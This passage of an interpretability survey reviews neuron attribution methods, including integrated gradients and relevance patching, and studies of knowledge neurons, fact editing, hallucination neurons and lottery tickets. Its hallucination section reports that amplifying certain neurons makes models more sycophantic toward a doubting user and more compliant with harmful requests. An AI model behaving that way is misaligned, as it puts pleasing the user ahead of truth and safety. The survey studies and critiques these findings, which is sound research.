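If y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both neurons are at 1, their sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron leaves y at 1. Both gradients are zero, and so are both attribution scores, even though setting both neurons to zero would lower y from 1 to 0.

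Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline h′ to the actual values h:

IG_i = (h_i − h′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_i (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

With a baseline of zero, both neurons equal α along the path and their sum is 2α. The slope of y with respect to each neuron is 1 until α reaches ½, and 0 after that, so each neuron gets a score of ½. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in y. Integrated gradients scores add up to the full change in the output for any smooth function.

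But the plain gradient isn't wrong about either neuron alone. If we set only h₁ to zero, y is still min(1, 1) = 1. The function is a continuous version of the OR network, and max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) is the corresponding version of the AND network. At h₁ = h₂ = 1, the scores are:

| | min(1, h₁ + h₂) | max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in y when one neuron is set to zero | 0 | 1 |
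| Integrated gradients, each neuron | ½ | ½ |
| Drop in y when both are set to zero | 1 | 1 |

Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients divides the credit equally between the two neurons in both cases, so it shows that they matter but not whether they are redundant.

Different ways of applying the method inside a network can give different results. In the formula that Arora and colleagues use, one neuron moves along the path while the rest of the model runs on the original prompt. If computed exactly, that integral would equal the effect of patching that neuron alone, which is again zero in the saturated example. Another version moves the model's input along the path and collects each neuron's gradients along the way.

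Researchers approximate the integral with an average over a few steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. This is practical when all the neurons in a layer can share the passes, but takes too much compute when each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that running ten steps separately for each attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with eight billion weights.

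### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but take the gradient in an altered copy of the model, whose nonlinear steps they have replaced with linear ones:

RelP(v) = (v − v′) · ∂m_linear/∂v

The copy gives the same output as the original on the prompt in question and differs only in the backward pass. For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues use these replacements:

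| Step | In the model | In the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x_j / RMS(x) | RMS(x) is a constant |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in the MLP block | x · s(x), with s(x) between 0 and 1 | s(x) is a constant |
| Attention | value vectors weighted by how well query and key match | the attention weights are constants |
| Product of gate and up-projection | g · u | the gradient is halved |

The same treatment works on the saturated example. When h₁ + h₂ = 2, min(1, h₁ + h₂) multiplies the sum by ½. If we freeze that factor, the slope for each neuron is ½, and so is each score.

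Halving the gradient prevents double counting. Suppose an input makes g = 2 and u = 3, so their product is 6. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives 6 for its effect through g and 6 for its effect through u, or 12 in total. Without halving, a score would double each time its path went through a gated MLP block.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.195 for attribution patching and 0.992 for RelP. In GPT-2 large, the correlations were 0.006 and 0.956. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2-7B, from 0.471 to 0.622. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching was slightly better than RelP, at 0.979 against 0.962. These correlations are for whole layer outputs at each position, so they don't measure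 how well RelP ranks single neurons.

Because these rules freeze the attention weights, RelP also gives a score of zero to any neuron whose only effect is to change where a later head attends.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues used these scores to test whether neurons are a worse unit for explaining a model than the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model and computes a longer list of features,

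f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned and g is a nonlinear function. Training pushes most of the features to zero on any given input while still letting a second matrix rebuild x from the rest. The rebuilt vector is never perfect, and the remaining error has no interpretation.

The task was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues scored the parts of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts, each pair having one prompt with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They kept the highest-scoring parts, replaced the activations of the others with their means, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

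Using integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP activations, which are the neurons, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which are the entries of the vector that the down-projection writes to the residual stream. The neuron circuits were smaller even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output entries. The researchers suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align what it represents with single neurons. Nothing similar applies to the output entries, and one active neuron usually changes thousands of them.

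Many earlier comparisons used the outputs, which made neurons look worse than they are. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features under integrated gradients, but RelP closed that gap too. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were therefore about as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and using them introduced no reconstruction error and required no extra training. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights.

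For this choice between two verb forms, the 200 neurons are, as a set, both sufficient and necessary in a restricted sense. Arora and colleagues considered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working throughout. They counted the same neuron at two positions as two neurons. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

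RelP's advantage also seems to depend on the size of the components. The MIB benchmark tests circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On Llama 3.1, the faithfulness of these circuits differed from 1 by an average of 0.08 across many circuit sizes, for both RelP and plain attribution patching.

### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement task has only one step, so Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 50, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model presumably has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

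For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers then chose 23 with especially meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them by role into six groups: "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model had found the same six roles using learned features instead of neurons.

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. One "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

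This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence that these 23 neurons are the mechanism, because the researchers chose them by hand from a longer list and chose a multiplier for each group. A multiplier of −4 also changes an activation much more than removing it would.

Attribution scores sometimes reveal that a neuron has a role that isn't in its description. Arora and colleagues ran the same model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The description of neuron 10677 in layer 21 is about the word "and" before lists, but the neuron's attribution score separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which isn't useful for decimal addition, and found none.

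### A circuit that changes during training

Yao and colleagues used RelP to follow subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m. Their sentences had a second noun before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". At several points in training, they ranked the neurons at the subject by RelP and counted how many of the top neurons they needed to form a circuit that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit's neurons. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they insert those neurons' activations from the sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. This is the weaker sense of sufficiency, since the rest of the model keeps running.

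A model's behaviour can stay almost constant while the neurons responsible for it change. Pythia-1b had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99% and the number of neurons responsible was 555. That number fell to 42 by step 8,000 and 21 by step 18,000, and was 31 at the end, while accuracy stayed near 95% or above. The main attention head carrying the information to the verb also changed, from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13. In eight of the ten smaller models, the number of neurons fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. In the other two, it rose again when the loss suddenly rose during training.

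For the final Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They chose most of the candidates with RelP and a few by other methods. The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Using every neuron in the layers and positions they considered, about 6,000 times as many, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, but adding an adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") lowers its sufficiency to 42%. Yao and colleagues don't consider it the complete mechanism, because other heads and positions carry some of the information.

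Yao and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on RelP. Integrated gradients with eight steps agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. The top of such a ranking seems much more dependable than the rest, because a change within RelP affected it less. For the original ranking, they had blocked gradients from passing through other MLP blocks, so that a neuron got no credit for effects that later neurons passed on. When they removed this restriction, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

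### When the estimates fail

Like weight-times-gradient pruning, attribution patching keeps only the first term of the slope-and-curvature formula. Zhang and Wang trace most of its error to the missing second term, the curvature. They found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

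Their method computes the second term with one extra backward pass, or divides the change into several smaller steps and corrects each. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
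| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot. Estimates for the factual task, where a random token replaced one of the words, were inaccurate even with five steps. For neurons measured after their nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error by only 2–7%.

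Kramár and colleagues describe two ways attribution patching can miss an important part of a network. In the first, a head's attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient is nearly zero, although the counterfactual prompt would change the weight substantially. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what follows. In the second, a part's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the other is −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the second by 11% makes the total nearly zero. Such cancellation may be common, since later layers often oppose earlier ones. They fix this by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results.

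Sometimes the estimates don't correlate with the measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of 0.089 between attribution patching and real patching, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the change to the instruction involved a direction, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

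The choice of baseline also affects the scores. If a neuron's activation is 5 on both prompts, attribution patching with a counterfactual gives it a score of zero, but with a baseline of zero its score is 5 times its gradient. A zero baseline needs no second prompt, but it tends to select neurons that are always active. Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 such neurons by hand from their circuits for the capital questions. Yao and colleagues, however, found that both baselines ranked the top 50 neurons identically, probably because many of those neurons detect plural subjects and are close to zero for singular ones.

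### Checking the estimates by ablation

Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide what to test first. They actually patch the parts in order of rank, which removes those the estimate overrated. To look for parts it underrated, they patch random subsets of the remaining parts. If none of these subsets has much effect, they can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

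A few real measurements can also improve the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error tended to be similar across prompts. Zhang and Wang instead use the ratio of the second term to the first to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, this method flagged 40% of the parts, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though most of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

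Patching the top neurons one at a time would wrongly reject both neurons in the saturated example, so researchers also need to ablate the selected neurons together, and then ablate everything except them.

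## Neurons said to hold facts or drive behaviours

Researchers have used attribution scores and probes to argue that a few neurons hold a fact, or drive a behaviour such as making things up. This is a stronger claim than saying that a neuron affects one output. If a neuron holds the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, it should affect the model's answer however we word the question, and changing the neuron should also change answers to other questions that depend on the fact.

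### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in text. The version they used has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons. Their dataset had 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth", with about nine wordings per relation. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___".

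They scored each neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, moving that neuron alone from zero to its normal activation and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum. They then narrowed these to neurons that passed the threshold for most wordings of the same fact, reasoning that a neuron for a particular word or sentence structure would drop out when the wording changed.

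This gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of wordings until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to relate to capitals in general rather than to Dublin.

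Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for their high activations changed the probability by only about 1%. A fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the right answer is often still the most probable one at that level.

This test is also less independent than it looks. An exact score of this kind equals the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone, so Dai and colleagues had already selected the neurons for the effect they then found. The test also shows that the effects persist when several neurons are removed at once.

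They also measured the neurons' average activation on new texts from the web. It was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random texts. This is good evidence that the neurons' activations predict whether a text expresses the fact.

Finally, they tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the output weights of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But adding a large multiple of the vector for "Paris" to the output weights of any neuron that is active on the prompt will push the model towards "Paris", whatever the neuron did before. Equally active neurons would have been a better control than random ones, many of which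 may have been inactive.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for neurons that support the correct word. They found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". The searches for grammar and for facts found similarly small groups of neurons, both in the last layers.

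Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several" and "both", including words that hadn't been part of the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't plural but usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

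The grammar neurons show that a high score and a clear effect on probabilities aren't enough to identify a stored fact. MLP blocks could still store facts, since a network could keep both grammar and facts there. The more direct objection concerns the size of the effect. Editing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. If deactivating a set of neurons doesn't change an answer, the set isn't necessary for that answer, although other neurons may duplicate its function.

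### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed a different way to locate facts, called causal tracing. It starts by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token, and measures

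tracing effect = P(answer | noise, restored layers) − P(answer | noise)

If restoring some MLP outputs raised the probability to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability that the noise removed. Restoring outputs tests sufficiency only in the weaker sense.

On average, the largest effects were in early and middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues used this to choose where to apply ROME, which changes a fact by adding a simple correction to one layer's down-projection. ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

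Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact predicts where an edit to it will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that the standard methods edit.

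The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. However, the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success. Hase and colleagues also designed editing tasks to resemble causal tracing more closely, including one that made the model produce the true answer from a noised subject. Across all these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

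Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has accumulated across many others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing may correctly locate the original information, but editing there has no special advantage. This weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the fact was. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

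Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits are also narrow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because the two phrases mean the same thing. The reversed prompt may be too strict a test, since a network could store the two directions separately.

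Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept the criticism of causal tracing but defend the wider idea that knowing where a fact is can help to change it. They argue that measuring effects on the output tends to find the parts that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Many facts share these parts, and editing them can leave the fact itself available to later layers.

Guo and colleagues looked for the layers that retrieve a fact. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer's activations and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change the answers, and repeated this for equally large sets of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random. In tests on three models with seven to nine billion weights, edits to the retrieval layers held up better when the researchers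 asked the questions in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. Editing the parts chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model. These results support locating facts in whole MLP layers, but not in a handful of neurons.

### Later evidence about facts

More recent work suggests that a fact does not have a single set of neurons reserved for it. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons that respond to a relation rather than to one fact. Switching off more of these neurons impaired recall of more facts, and some of the neurons served two relations with little in common. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites evidence that different sets of neurons can encode the same fact, as in the OR network.

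*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that single neurons have weak effects on facts and respond to unrelated facts, and that learned features are better units. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons and features give circuits of similar size, which is a reason for caution about that comparison, although they studied grammar rather than facts.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts, in one 3,072-neuron layer of a model. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Neurons that stored separate facts should have differed between prompts about Paris and prompts about Jupiter. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct the model towards common function words, and that the facts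 arrive through attention.

That result is hard to reconcile with the scoring method, since zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the right answer's probability. A rise from zeroing 20 neurons would have to come from interactions between them, ranking the scores by absolute size, or errors in the estimated scores. The experiment also used few prompts and did not use BERT, the model in which facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

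Localisation methods are hard to test because nobody knows where a trained model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. It therefore fixes, before the model sees certain information in training, which weights will store that information, so that researchers can compare a method's result with a known location.

### Hallucination neurons

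*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several claims about neurons that drive behaviours. The activations of skill neurons predict the right label for a task, and similar tasks share more of these neurons. Researchers identified safety neurons by comparing activations while models generated text, and found that they overlap considerably with neurons for helpfulness.

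Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons behind hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods fluently and confidently. They sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer, which excluded mistakes due to chance in the sampling. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the model's answer.

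Next, they calculated how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output at a token:

c_j = |z_j| · ‖d_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the neuron's activation, d_j is its column of the down-projection, and h is the output of the MLP block. The score measures the size of the neuron's contribution and ignores its direction. If one neuron adds (3, 0) and another adds (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0) and the scores are 3 and 2, so the scores aren't shares of a total. Unlike an attribution score, the score also doesn't depend on which token the model produces.

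Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's score separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens of each response. They labelled only the answer tokens of false responses as hallucination, so that the probe wouldn't pick neurons that are active for every answer or every sentence. They then trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of hallucination as s(θ·x), where x lists the neurons' scores, θ lists their weights in the probe, and s converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

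prediction error + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the hallucination neurons, or H-neurons, and λ determines how many there are. Gao and colleagues chose λ to make the probe accurate while keeping the model's TriviaQA accuracy high when they suppressed the selected neurons.

They tested the probe on new responses and compared it with probes trained on the same number of random neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column has questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Each cell gives the accuracy of random neurons, then that of H-neurons:

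| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA (%) | BioASQ (%) | Invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 61.7 → 78.4 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 61.1 → 81.0 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 62.0 → 76.9 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 65.2 → 83.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 56.1 → 70.1 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
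| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 68.4 → 82.7 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, the H-neurons were ahead by 8 to 15 points. These are large gains from very few neurons, since two per 100,000 is only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. But that model's probe did worse than random neurons on invented entities, although Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

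Even the random neurons reached 56–68% on TriviaQA, where guessing would give about 50%, so many neurons must carry some of the signal. For questions about invented entities, the truthful response is presumably "I don't know", so a probe could do well by distinguishing answers from refusals. This may be why random neurons reached 80.9% on these questions in Mistral-7B.

Gao and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining, to the base versions of the models, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. The probes still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance. This suggests the signal arises when a model first learns to predict text.

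### The over-compliance reading

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and ran four tests. In the first, the model was asked questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of cats' feathers. In the second, it was given a text containing false information. In the third, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth measured compliance with harmful requests.

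Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests and fell when the factor was below 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. On this reading, a model hallucinates because it tends to give the answer the user expects.

The reading is plausible, and the fall under suppression is evidence against one alternative, that any disturbance makes a model more gullible. But Gao and colleagues describe no control with random neurons for the scaling experiment. The effect also didn't always change steadily with the scaling factor. In Gemma-3-4B, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first rose and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may produce activations outside the model's normal range.

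### Why an L1 probe picks arbitrary neurons

A sparse probe may give the impression that the neurons it leaves out have nothing to do with hallucination. This doesn't follow when neurons are correlated. Suppose neuron B's score is always 1.01 times neuron A's, and the probe needs their weighted sum to equal A's score. Any weights with θ_A + 1.01 θ_B = 1 give exactly the same predictions, but the penalties differ:

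| θ_A | θ_B | L1 penalty, sum of absolute weights | L2 penalty, sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

A and B carry the same information, but B's scores are 1% larger, so the L1 penalty is lowest when B gets all the weight, and the probe discards A. An L2 penalty is lowest when the two share the weight almost equally. In real data, correlated neurons also differ by some noise, so a slightly different sample of questions can change which one the L1 probe keeps.

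### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues turned this concern into five tests and applied them to H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Each model has 348,160 MLP neurons. They followed the original method closely, using a fixed penalty and somewhat different rules for labelling responses.

Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, the probe reached 0.811 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.974 on BioASQ with eight and 0.628 on NQ-Open with four. They describe their gains on TriviaQA and BioASQ as larger than the original ones, but they compare their AUROC above chance with the original accuracy above random neurons, which are different quantities.

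The first three diagnostics ask whether the choice of neurons is unique. The TriviaQA column is from a separate run that selected ten neurons:

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap (Jaccard index) between selections from resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
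| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The probe left out a close correlate of 19 of the 22 neurons. How distinctive this is of H-neurons depends on how many randomly chosen neurons also have a close correlate that was left out. Resampled selections overlap far more than random ones would. Their Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons, but about four of the ten would change if the researchers had drawn different questions. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb.

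Another diagnostic is to compare the neurons selected on different datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Even so, the probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so probes with no neurons in common can detect much the same thing. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma, which makes it a reasonable candidate for closer study.

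The remaining diagnostic compares suppressing the H-neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions and five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Intact | H-neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

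They conclude that H-neurons have a causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce, but the figures give this little support. On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions out of 500. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 compares suppression with the intact model, so it isn't evidence that H-neurons differ from random ones. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

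Another difficulty is that suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy, when one might expect it to raise accuracy if these neurons caused false answers. The over-compliance reading may explain this. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as incorrect, so a model that refuses instead of guessing would lose the points it used to gain from lucky guesses. Testing this would require counting refusals and false answers separately.

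### Other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the probes work across subjects. They used five models with three to eight billion weights and six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding flaws in code. They trained a probe on each task and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a probe was trained for and 0.563 on the others. Probes transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions.

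Some probes did much worse than chance. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be false than incorrect ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that hallucination has different mechanisms in different domains.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting which answer the model gives, rather than whether that answer is false. Cavus and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and several of their tasks ask the model to choose from a few fixed labels. If a model answers "positive" too often when judging financial news, neurons that are active when it writes "positive" will predict its errors only on that task. Transfer between the study's three question-answering datasets was better, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, which fits this explanation.

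Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons in three of the models. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers on the same task by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that H-neurons are useful markers of hallucination but not a means of controlling it. But neither they nor Cavus and colleagues repeated the four compliance tests, so the claim about over-compliance still depends on the original experiment.

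### A more stable selection

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied the references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes from memory. They used a probe to look for separate sets of neurons behind errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the identifiers of published works). The probe's penalty combined L1 with a little L2, which encourages correlated neurons to enter or leave the selection together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million. No neuron met the 60% threshold when they shuffled the labels.

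The procedure addresses instability, but it doesn't show that other neurons lack the same information. For that, and for any causal role, one needs interventions. Chen and colleagues set each field's neurons to zero and checked the new references:

| Field | Accuracy, intact model (%) | Field's own neurons suppressed (%) | Random neurons suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
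| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Suppression improved titles and authors but made years and venues worse. It did better than suppressing random neurons in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Each condition had only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references. Suppressing random neurons, a few hundred at most, lowered title accuracy by a surprisingly large 16 points. This suggests that small disturbances of any kind can change which references the model writes.

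Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced title accuracy to 4.7%, and Chen and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence that the neurons have a causal role. But it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so the amplification seems to have damaged the model's ability to write references in general. They ran the random control only for suppression, and amplifying equally active neurons that the probe hadn't selected might have had the same effect.

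## Lottery tickets, the sparse subnetworks that can be trained alone

The experiments on hallucination and citation neurons changed parts of trained models. A part can also matter because it could learn a task without the rest of the network. The best-known research on this kind of importance is about winning tickets, sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained alone from its early weights.

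Pruning can often remove most of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy. But if the surviving connections are given new random weights and trained again, the smaller network usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate than the full one. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether the surviving connections would do better with the random weights they had before training.

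### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Let θ₀ be the network's random initial weights, and let m be a mask. The subnetwork then starts from m ⊙ θ₀, and the removed weights stay at zero throughout training. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out validation data at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork does so at step j′, with accuracy a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask satisfies

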